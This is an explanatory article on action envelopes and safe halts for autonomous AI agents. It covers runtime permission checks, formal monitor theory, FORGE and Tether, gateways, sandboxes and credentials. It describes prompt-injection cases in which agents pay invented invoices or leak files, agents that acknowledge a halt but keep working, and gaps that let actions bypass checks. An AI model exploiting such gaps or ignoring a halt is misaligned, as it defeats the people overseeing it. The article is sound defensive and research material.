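# Action envelopes and safe halts for autonomous AI agents

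## What action envelopes and safe halts are

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can run commands, change files, send messages or pay bills. An action envelope is an explicit limit on what an agent may do, and something other than the agent checks that limit while the agent runs. A safe halt is a specified way of stopping the agent in the middle of a task so that what it leaves behind does no further harm. Both ideas have precedents in computer security and industrial safety. Both also have gaps, because an envelope blocks only what its authors managed to describe, and a halt begins only once a person or monitoring program detects a reason to stop the agent.

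### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests an action, such as a call to a payment function with the supplier and amount filled in. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the tool call, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or something interrupts it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness broadly, as all the infrastructure outside the model that connects it to the world, including permission systems, sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and logging of the agent's actions.

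*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for software that checks agents' actions, describes a user asking an assistant to summarise the quarter's sales and email the report to the company's leaders. The agent splits the request into smaller tasks, queries a sales database with one tool and sends the report with another. Each tool runs with credentials delegated from the user, so the email is actually sent, and nobody can filter it afterwards the way a website can filter a chatbot's reply. According to Errico, agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than a person can read.

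The credentials matter more because the model's requests don't always reflect what the user wanted. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, a document or an image, so that the model treats them as part of its task. Errico concludes from this that security can't rely on a model's apparent intent, and that requests should be checked at the point where they turn into actions.

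### The parts of an envelope

An action envelope is the explicit set of operations an agent may carry out, with their permitted targets, amounts and conditions. The place where a program compares an action with that set, before the action takes effect, is the enforcement point. Consider a company that lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. Its envelope, together with the events that must stop the agent, might look like this:

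| Part | Setting for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Operations | Read invoices and purchase orders, pay an invoice, write to the ledger |
| Arguments | Each payment request carries an invoice number, an amount in euros and a bank account |
| Targets | Suppliers on an approved list, at the bank account on file |
| Amounts | At most 5,000 euros per payment and 20,000 euros per day |
| Time | Working days, 8:00 to 18:00 |
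| Preconditions | A purchase order exists, and the ledger shows no earlier payment of the invoice |
| Cases for a person | First payment to a new supplier; an invoice that differs from its purchase order |
| Events that halt the agent | A stop order from the finance office; a mismatch between ledger and bank record; a change to a supplier's bank account during the run; a lasting failure of the payment check |

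Most of these conditions concern a single request. The daily cap is a stateful rule, meaning that it also depends on what the agent has already done. If S is the total the agent has paid so far that day, a request for x euros passes only if x ≤ 5,000 and S + x ≤ 20,000. A check that keeps no running total cannot apply the second condition.

The check can allow an action, refer it to a person, or deny it. An invoice for 3,200 euros from a known supplier goes through if it matches its order. If the supplier joined the list yesterday, the same invoice waits for someone in the finance office to decide. The check denies a payment of 5,001 euros, however good the reason for it, and a member of staff has to make the payment by other means.

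Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has rules of these kinds. According to its documentation, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An allow rule, even a narrower one, therefore cannot create an exception to a deny rule. Users can also add their own programs, called hooks, which inspect a tool call before the rules are checked. A hook can refuse the call, but its approval does not bypass the deny and ask rules. Some designs add other answers, such as "modify" and "defer" in Errico's specification. "Defer" suspends an action when the available information does not support a decision either way. His example is an agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance window, which may be legitimate.

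Two defaults determine much of an envelope's strength. The first is how it treats actions that nobody thought to list. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a closed-world rule, which refuses any consequential action outside the listed set. Under this rule, the invoice agent cannot open a new bank account, even though the table doesn't explicitly forbid it. The second default is what happens when the check breaks or cannot decide. A system that fails closed refuses the action. If the list of approved suppliers is unreachable, a payment system that fails closed pays nobody, so some suppliers are paid late. One that fails open keeps paying without checking whether the suppliers are approved. Claude Code takes a middle course with shell commands it cannot fully parse and asks the user for approval.

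Shajari also defines precisely when one envelope is tighter than another. Envelope A is no more permissive than envelope B if it is no more permissive in any governed respect. B then admits every request that A admits. Many pairs of envelopes can't be ranked this way. For example, if a company raises the invoice agent's limit to 8,000 euros and halves its supplier list, the new envelope is neither tighter nor looser than the old one. So a company that says it has tightened an agent's permissions may also have loosened some of them.

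An envelope can also change between the check and the action. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order passes under version 41 of its limits and then sits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A program that treats the earlier approval as final will execute an order that the agent no longer has authority to place. In Shajari's design, the enforcement point rejects the stale order, and any second attempt needs a complete new check under version 42. The tests so far cover only trading with a simulated broker, so they are better evidence that the mechanism can work than of how it would perform at a bank.

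### One idea, many names

The term "action envelope" is not standardised. *Capability Envelopes*, an unsigned blog post, uses that phrase for the boundary around what an agent may read, write, execute and escalate without human intervention. Other variants are Shajari's "effective-authority envelope" and "autonomy envelope", while product documentation mostly uses "permissions" or "permission policy". *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses "delegation envelope" and defines it as the set of actions that pass all four tests: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. The agent acts alone inside the set, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The same work also gives a probabilistic version for cases where a program must infer from natural language whether a test is met. In that version, the required confidence never falls as severity rises, so a large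 payment would generally need stronger evidence than a small one.

These names mean roughly the same thing, with differences in what the set contains. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) instead uses "action envelope" for a portable record attached to a single action. The record contains the action's goal, the authority for it and the workflow it belongs to. It describes the action more than it limits it, although it does list the allowed systems and actions.

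### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an envelope

A developer can write "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the prompt, the text that the model receives with its task. This probably lowers the number of oversized payments the model requests, but the harness will still carry out any payment the model does request, whether it is for 50 euros or 50,000. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. The model also receives injected instructions the same way it receives the developer's, as text to take into account.

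Ng and colleagues extend the argument to training. A model trained to behave safely has learned a statistical tendency from examples, whereas a rule that shell commands need human approval is a formal condition that holds even for inputs nobody foresaw. They concede that people and agents can game formal rules too, but claim that such failures are visible and quick to repair, while a flaw in a trained tendency can stay hidden and grow. This is a position paper, and the contrast seems somewhat overstated, since a badly written rule can also let harmful actions through unnoticed for months. Even so, training and prompts affect only which actions the model proposes, so controlling which of them take effect requires a check outside the model. A sensible deployment uses both, if only because an agent whose actions are constantly blocked gets little done.

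### The safe halt

A safe state is a condition in which the agent can be left without causing further harm. A safe halt is a specified procedure that brings a running agent to a safe state and records what was done and left undone. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems so that the systems halt "in a safe state", but Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act is rarely specific enough to settle what counts as a safe state.

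The invoice agent is hard to stop safely because some of its actions may already be under way. Suppose someone kills the agent's process one second after the harness has sent a payment of 4,800 euros to the bank, but before it has written the ledger entry. The payment is an in-flight action, meaning that another system has it and its result is not yet known. The bank makes the payment, but the ledger still shows the invoice as open. When the agent restarts the next morning, the precondition "no earlier payment" appears to hold, and the agent pays the supplier again. The abrupt stop has disabled the envelope's protection against duplicate payments. This agent would be in a safe state if no payment were waiting in the queue, the agent had lost access to the bank, and the finance office had a list of every payment whose outcome was still unknown.

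This is why "kill switch" is a poor name for the whole procedure. Perez objects that the phrase treats stopping as mechanical and as a single step from running to not running. He compares an escalator, where pressing the red button is generally safe, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Standards for industrial machines therefore recognise several categories of stop. A kill switch on the invoice agent ends the process and leaves the ledger in whatever state it was in at that moment.

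A pause suspends work that is meant to resume later. It may leave the agent's credentials active and payments queued, which is acceptable for a short break but less so if the agent was stopped because of suspected fraud. A rollback restores an earlier condition. It works for files and database entries that someone has kept copies of, but not for a completed bank transfer. The transfer can only be compensated for by a later action that offsets it, such as a refund that the supplier has to agree to. A safe halt may include a pause or a rollback, but it differs from both because it must reach a particular condition and leave a particular record.

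Researchers who test agents have turned the idea of a safe halt into criteria. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes a safe response to an interruption as a sequence: check the control signal and give it priority, stop changing things, hold or cancel pending operations, save a checkpoint, report the paused status, and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the signal but keeps working fails the test. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) counts an agent as stopped if it issues no further command after the halt.

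Both tests concern an agent that cooperates. The harness can get much of the same result without the model's cooperation by refusing all further tool calls and withdrawing the credentials. Perez argues from theoretical work on shutdown that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for mechanisms that stop single actions as well as whole runs. It also calls for reliable tracking of work delegated to other agents, since they may keep working after the first agent stops, and for a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unwarranted.

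### How the two divide the work

The envelope limits harm before an action takes effect, and the halt limits it afterwards. Each depends on the other. Suppose an injected instruction makes the invoice agent pay invented invoices at the maximum of 5,000 euros, one hundred times a minute, and every request meets the other conditions. With only the limit per payment in place, the agent pays out 500,000 euros before a stop order arrives one minute later. With the daily cap, the check refuses every payment after the fourth, so the agent pays out only 20,000 euros and the finance office has the rest of the day to notice.

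The halt deals with harm that the envelope permits. For example, a dishonest supplier on the approved list could bill against a real purchase order for goods that never arrived, and break none of the rules in the table. Without a halt, the agent could keep paying such invoices up to the cap every working day. Once someone in the warehouse reports the missing goods, a halt stops the payments, and the company can try to recover what it has already paid.

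Perez emphasizes the envelope because a stop may fail or meet resistance. He wants regulation to move towards permissions that constrain a system before a stop is needed, and towards outside controls that do not rely on the agent's cooperation. Someone other than the owner may also stop an agent. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's test agents without knowing whose they were.

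### Where the ideas come from

The enforcement point goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. To guard against a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run his own programs, the study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed these requirements. Most of it ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks, and with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. An agent under prompt injection is a fairly close match for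 the malicious user, because it also holds valid credentials and issues requests that its owner never intended.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still teach. One of them, least privilege, means giving a program only the powers its job requires. Errico finds that agents commonly have more than that, and mentions a calendar integration with administrator access to a company's whole workspace. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", as worded in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*. This is the closed-world rule for unlisted actions. Failing closed applies the same caution when a check breaks down, by blocking the action.

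The word "envelope" recalls an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. In many airliners with electronic controls, computers keep the aircraft inside part of that range even if the pilot pulls the stick further, usually by reducing the command instead of refusing it. Test pilots can measure the boundaries of a flight envelope because aerodynamics and the strength of the airframe set them. But someone in the finance office had to choose the 5,000-euro limit, and it may be wrong. The comparison also helps explain safe halts, because the crew has to land an aircraft before it is safe to switch it off.

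## Formal results on what an envelope can enforce

Well before anyone built AI agents, computer scientists worked out which rules a run-time check can enforce. Their results apply to agents almost unchanged, because they treated the monitored program as a black box that might attempt anything. To apply these results to the invoice agent, we need to describe its envelope more exactly than a table of limits does.

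### From a table to an automaton

The envelope is a decision function with four inputs:

d(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or deny

For the invoice agent, each payment request supplies the tool and its arguments, and the table of limits is the policy. The state is whatever the check stores, such as the day's running total S. The check does not take the model's reasons for the request as input. A second function updates the state, changing S to S + x if the check allows a payment of x euros and leaving S unchanged if it denies the payment. "Ask" passes the decision to a person, who allows or denies the request, so the formal work mostly deals with "allow" and "deny".

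A harness can have this structure even if no one has proved anything about it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes one in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them, with permission modes and requests for confirmation. The paper states that the harness offers no formal safety guarantee.

Applying the function to one action after another gives an automaton, a machine that reads a sequence of steps and changes state as it goes. Schneider illustrates this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one. For the invoice agent's spending limits, the state is S, which starts at 0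 each morning, and the automaton has no transition for a payment that would break either limit.

### Safety and liveness

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps taken so far and can do nothing except stop the program. He derived three conditions:

- The policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor never sees the runs that didn't happen.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, no continuation may put it right. The program might end at that point, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope of a later remedy.
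- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor never has an occasion to act.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, such as "Never pay more than 20,000 euros in a day." A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent paying every valid invoice. The agent could still pay an invoice tomorrow however long it has been waiting, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid. Schneider makes the same point with a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

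A monitor can't enforce a real-time deadline by halting the agent. "Pay every valid invoice within 30 days" is formally a safety property, because the rule has been broken if a valid invoice is still unpaid on day 31. But the deadline still passes if the monitor halts the agent. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

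Secrecy is harder to enforce because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent had the secret been different, and no single run contains that information. Monitors instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after a file read, which also blocks some harmless messages. Extra strictness never violates a safety property. A monitor that permits nothing satisfies every safety property, so a proof of safety is no evidence that the agent can still do its job.

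### A limit with memory

A monitor can enforce rules about an agent's past actions. Basin et al. (2012) classify access rules that depend on history as safety properties, and the daily cap is one such rule.

Suppose the invoice agent requests forty payments of 4,900 euros in one day. The per-payment limit alone would allow all of them, a total of 196,000 euros. With the daily cap, S reaches 19,600 after four payments, and the check rejects the fifth. The cap limits how fast money leaves, but not the total. If nobody notices, the agent can pay out the same 196,000 euros over ten working days.

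The rule also works only if the check keeps S accurate. If S is 14,700 and two requests for 4,900 arrive at once, two copies of the check may both read 14,700 and both allow the payment. To prevent this, the check has to read and update S in one indivisible step. If a company runs five copies of the agent and each keeps its own total, the actual cap is 100,000 euros.

The check can allow a harmful payment even when it computes everything correctly. Suppose a fraudster persuaded a clerk last week to replace a supplier's bank account in the company's records. A genuine invoice for 3,200 euros arrives, with a matching purchase order. The account in the payment request matches the one on file and both limits hold, so the check allows the payment. The halt for accounts that change during a run doesn't trigger, because the change happened before the run. The payment is harmful because the account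 belongs to someone else, and none of the function's inputs represents who owns an account. If someone anticipated this kind of fraud, the company could add the date of the last change as an input and require a person to approve payments to recently changed accounts, which would probably catch it.

### Editing the actions instead of stopping the run

Checks on agents usually refuse one call and let the model try something else, rather than ending the run. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can intervene without stopping the program. Their truncation automaton can only stop the program, as in Schneider's work. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

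The benefit of the extra powers depends on how closely the monitor must preserve a run that obeys the policy. Under what Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must pass every action of such a run unchanged before it examines the next one. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all these automata then enforce exactly the safety properties, so editing adds nothing. To gain anything, the monitor would have to alter a sequence that violates the policy so far but might satisfy it after further actions. Once the monitor has altered that sequence, it can no longer pass the obedient run through unchanged.

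Effective enforcement, as Ligatti and colleagues define it, requires only that the result be equivalent. One of their examples requires users to log in with authentication, on a system where an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce this policy. If it lets the unauthenticated login through, the authenticated one may never follow, and if it stops the program, it may cut off a valid sequence. A suppression automaton can enforce the policy by dropping the unauthenticated login and waiting for the authenticated one.

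For the invoice agent, an edit automaton could enforce the rule that every payment has a ledger entry. When the agent requests a payment, the monitor sends the payment and writes the entry itself, then drops the agent's own entry as a duplicate. This helps prevent the double payment that an abrupt stop can cause. But the monitor can only add actions it is able to perform, so it can't supply a warehouse's confirmation that the goods arrived.

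Agents also fit the weaker standard poorly. Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement for programs that need each action to return a value before they continue, and agents work this way. If a monitor holds back a balance query until it knows how the run will turn out, the model has no result to read. So editing seems useful for bookkeeping around an action, but much less useful for ensuring that a task gets finished.

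### FORGE: rules about where an action came from

Many harmful actions look ordinary in isolation. Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an injected instruction, the agent reads a confidential file because of it, and then it tries to send an email to an outside address. Sending email is part of the job, and so is reading files. The harm comes from the combination. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for rules about such combinations. It works as follows:

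1. Wrappers around the agent software record every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph. An arrow runs to each event from the events that may have influenced it.
2. When an agent attempts an action, a wrapper suspends the call. FORGE finds the message that led to it and waits until the rule engine has received everything that message depends on.
3. The monitor collects facts about the action and its arguments, the authenticated identity and role of whoever is behind it, and the graph.
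4. The engine derives everything that follows from these facts under the policy. If it derives a denial, FORGE blocks the action and tells the agent why. If it derives only a permission, the action goes ahead. If it derives neither, a default applies.

Authors write the policies in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules that comes from database research. The rule for the email reads:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

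FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside, is tainted (meaning untrusted input has influenced it), and carries sensitive data. Two further rules mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because this definition is recursive, it tracks influence through any number of messages and from one agent to another. FORGE builds its dependency graph cautiously, assuming that a model's message depends on everything in the history the model received.

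Evaluating such rules always terminates and gives a single answer. Palumbo and colleagues argue from the design that no action the policy denies will execute, provided that every relevant action reaches the monitor and the facts describe events faithfully. Spending caps are awkward in FORGE because Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a policy author who wants a rate limit must track timestamps by hand.

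The largest security test used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which text returned by tools may carry injected instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In each of five rounds it attempted 97 tasks without an attack and made 949 runs under attack. These are the results when the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Check on the agent's actions | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
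|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of tools chosen by a model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The information-flow policy forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. Under the provenance policy, permission depends on whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. The same engine with the same guarantee completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy, so most of the practical difference comes from how people write the rules. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successful were attempts that FORGE had blocked. Without them, the attack success rate under the provenance policy falls to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded worked through the agent's final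 written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Blocking actions doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, after translating the airline's and the shop's written rules into Datalog. With blocking, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, probably because a refusal with an explanation lets the agent correct its mistake. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

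Another test used a system of five cooperating agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval for the session to query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE lengthened the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, because agents had to obtain approval after a refusal and try again. The check itself took a median of less than one millisecond in the customer-service tests.

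### Tether: a verified engine for shell commands

A call to a payment tool states what it will do, but a shell command often doesn't. A command that starts a Python script may read, change or upload almost anything, and a check that looks only at the command line can't tell. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address this by running the command before deciding on it:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes don't touch the real files. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
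2. It traces the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system.
3. It translates the trace into a short list of abstract actions, such as read, copy or upload.
4. A policy engine checks these actions against the policy and the current state. If it allows them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The state has three parts: a security label for every file and network address, a label T for the agent's working memory, and the agent's privilege level. When the agent reads a file with label L, T becomes the stricter of T and L. When it writes to a file, the file's label becomes the stricter of its old label and T. When it copies a file, the copy gets the same label and T doesn't change.

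Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because the copy changes the report's label from Public to Sensitive. A check without memory has to treat both uploads the same way. Tether still denies the second upload if the agent passes the data through several temporary files, because the label follows each copy.

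Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved four general properties: adding permissive rules can't override a local denial, nothing can bypass a policy that another policy requires, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested. For example, secret data never enters the agent's context if the run starts without any, and the agent can't gain higher privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. These proofs cover runs of any length.

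The proofs cover abstract actions but not the translation from system calls to those actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that translation. They generated workflows whose data flows they knew in advance, and they had a model attack the system on ten tasks. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time at first and never against the third version. This is decent evidence about the attacks they tried, but unlike a proof, it doesn't rule out that other attacks would succeed.

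The main evaluation used replays of recorded runs from two collections of software and system-administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs whose actions it can model, and wrongly blocked 74 (4.7%) of 1,590 harmless ones. In 17 of those cases, a command such as a text search had opened secret files, and Tether treated the agent as having read them. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews each proposed command, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's policy as text, Auto Mode stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer harmful ones, 89.2%.

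The perfect score comes from a comparison that covers only runs Tether can model, which favours Tether. Sistla and colleagues classify 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs as beyond what any formal monitor can catch, because somebody has to understand the content to see the harm. For example, an agent that slips a malicious change into a file it is supposed to edit breaks no rule about data flow. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so error rates on unfamiliar tasks are likely to be higher. Because the runs were recorded, the agent also couldn't respond to a refusal by trying another route.

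When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a false alarm rate of 4.7% means about 47 false alarms for each attack, and people who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

### What the proofs take for granted

A proof about an envelope covers only the actions that reach its check. Schneider warned that his rule against sending messages after a file read holds only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and that some of these lie deep inside a system. FORGE covers the agent frameworks and web libraries that its wrappers surround, and Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about code that communicates by other means. Tether blocks some channels that it can't trace. A stricter configuration also blocks background processes and database access, which closes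 the gap but prevents a good deal of ordinary software work. A proof can't establish how many actions reach the check in a deployed product, so this has to be measured.

The policy may also differ from what its author meant. Suppose the finance office's rule is "at most 20,000 euros per day". If the programmer reads "day" as a calendar day, the agent can pay 20,000 euros just before 18:00 and another 20,000 at 8:00 the next morning, which a limit over any 24-hour period would prevent. An engineer could prove either version correct, but the proof would not show which one the finance office wanted. FORGE can use a language model to turn written rules into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may drop or invent a clause, so they check that each written requirement has a rule and each rule has a written requirement. The properties that Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean also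 help, because a person can review one sentence about secret data more easily than 24 interacting rules. Good policies still take a long time to write, and Sistla and colleagues note that practical ones for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

Finally, the inputs may be false. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling a flight. The engine can verify that the customer gave a qualifying reason, but not that the reason is true. Tether relies on labels that people assign, so if someone marks a customer database as Public, the agent may upload it without breaking any rule. The invoice agent's check uses the bank account on file, so the finance office would have to catch the fraud earlier, for instance by phoning the supplier on a known number before changing the account.

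## Where envelopes are enforced and which actions the checks see

The proofs about FORGE and Tether hold only for actions that reach the check. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every action that can have an effect must first pass through an enforcement point. This is hard to achieve in practice because an agent can affect the outside world by many routes, and any one check covers only some of them. *Metis* (2026), a design for checking tool calls, points out that two tools can have the same effect while passing through different checks. For example, the invoice agent might be able to pay a supplier through its payment tool or through a general-purpose browser tool, and a limit on the payment tool would not restrict payments made through the browser.

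Suppose the agent requests a payment of 3,200 euros to a supplier on the approved list. A company can check the request at five points between the model and the bank, and the information available at each point is quite different.

### Inside the harness

The harness can check the request just before it carries out the tool call, when it has the most information: the tool's name, the invoice number, the amount, the account, the user's original request and everything the agent has done in the session. It can apply every row of the invoice agent's table, and it can also detect when the agent has drifted from the user's task. In one of Errico's examples, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting, and the agent ends up accessing confidential strategy documents after a series of individually reasonable steps.

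But the check covers only the calls that the harness sends to it. If an approved tool starts another program, the harness has checked the tool call but not what the program does next. A bug or a wrong setting in the agent's software can also disconnect the check. Developers can choose whether the harness then refuses all calls or lets them through, and Errico recommends refusing. The check adds little delay. Decisions in FORGE, which works at this level, typically took under a millisecond.

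A harness's own controls may also do less than their names suggest. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, which are ready-made harness software, using small programs without a model. Five of the six can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, if one step contains two actions and only one needs approval, the framework carries out the other during the pause. For example, if the invoice agent requests a payment to a new supplier and an email announcing it in the same step, the email could go out while the finance office is still deciding on the payment.

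Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action with an outside effect before it runs. In simulated customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond per write and refused no legitimate writes. The guarantee depends on every effect passing through SoundGate, so the developer has to close off all other routes.

### A gateway in front of the tools

Many agents reach their tools through tool servers, separate programs that offer tools over a shared protocol, most often the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A gateway sits between the harness and these servers and forwards only permitted requests. It receives the full payment request, so it can check the amount, the account and the supplier list. But it sees the user's original instructions only if the harness passes them on, so it may not be able to tell whether anyone asked for the payment.

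A gateway runs outside the agent's software, so a fault in the agent is less likely to disable it. It can also serve several agents at once, so all copies of the invoice agent can share one running total for the daily cap. If the gateway is the only route to the tool servers and it goes down, tool calls fail and invoices go unpaid until someone restarts it. According to Errico, a gateway doesn't cover direct web requests, database connections, local files or shell commands.

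*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a small proxy of this kind that runs on the user's own machine. The proxy took 0.198 milliseconds on average to decide and gave the expected answer for 13 of 14 test calls. The remaining call was to delete a temporary folder and should have gone to the user for approval. AgentWall refused it outright because a rule against deleting the whole disk checked only the start of the command. Nothing harmful happened, but an agent working on a real task would have been stuck. The test is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy elsewhere because it used only 14 calls, all chosen by the developer.

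### Isolation by the operating system

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so a sandbox at that level can confine the agent's processes, whichever tool or script started them. It can keep the invoice agent out of the payroll files, but it can't enforce the 5,000-euro limit because the payment appears there only as a process sending encrypted data to the bank, with no readable amount, supplier or invoice number. Errico concludes that a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can't meet AARM's requirements alone and should serve as a backstop.

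Ordinary sandboxes also tend to return a bare error code, which leaves the agent to guess what went wrong. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel-level check that gives a reason with each refusal, such as that the tests must run before the agent commits its code. The check slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and kernel compilation, a heavier job, by up to 8.4%.

Writing the rules is probably a bigger obstacle than the delay. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. Of these, 1,127 concerned something observable on the system, such as a command or a file's contents, but only 26.4% of those included every detail needed to enforce them. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't become a kernel rule until someone works out which command runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill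 in such details itself. The agent can add restrictions this way but can't loosen any that were in force before it started. If the kernel check fails to load, the agent runs without it unless the operator has required the check to load before the agent starts.

*Kairos* (2026) takes isolation further by closing every channel except those that pass through a monitor on the host. Coverage no longer depends on which tool the agent uses, but the monitor still has to decide which effects to allow. Whether an effect is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or refuse effects must therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The monitor in *Kairos* can also hold an effect, by staging file changes and delaying messages to outsiders, while the agent continues as if the effect had happened. If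 the monitor later refuses the effect, it has to notify the agent. Otherwise the invoice agent might mark an invoice as paid when the payment was never sent.

### A network allowlist

An allowlist lets the agent's machine contact only the addresses listed. The invoice agent needs little more than the bank and the ledger. The filter normally checks only the destination, so it cannot distinguish a payment of 3,200 euros to the supplier from one of 32,000 euros to a fraudster, since both are connections to the bank. It is more useful against leaks, because it can stop a program from sending supplier records to an unknown website even if the program never made a tool call.

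Checking an address against a list should cause almost no delay, so the main drawback is broken tasks. If a supplier's email links to an invoice on a portal that isn't on the list, the agent can't download the invoice until someone adds the portal. If the filter is the only way out, it also fails closed, meaning the agent loses all its connections when the filter goes down.

### The agent's credentials

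The bank makes the last check, which looks at the permissions attached to the agent's key. The company might have a key that can only make payments of up to 5,000 euros to registered recipients. These limits apply whichever route the request took, even if there were no earlier checks. However, the bank can't see the purchase order or tell the agent from another program that uses the same key.

This layer is only as precise as the other system's permissions. If the bank offers only "read" and "pay", the company can't express the limit there. An overly broad key is easy to miss because every legitimate payment still goes through. Narrow keys take work to maintain, and a task that needs a missing permission stops until someone grants it. AARM recommends short-lived credentials that cover one kind of operation, so a key issued for a query can't write anything.

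Credentials matter especially for agents that run on a vendor's computers, where the customer controls neither the harness nor the operating system. Errico wants vendors to offer a hook that waits for the customer's decision before each tool call. The customer would still have to trust the vendor to run the hook every time. Without a hook, the customer can check only the tools and accounts it gives the agent.

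### Putting an action into a standard form

Two requests for the same payment can look different. One may give the amount as "3200" and the other as "3,200.00 EUR", or they may list the fields in a different order. A check that compares raw text could allow one and refuse the other, so careful designs first convert each request into a standard form. AARM defines an action as a tuple:

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

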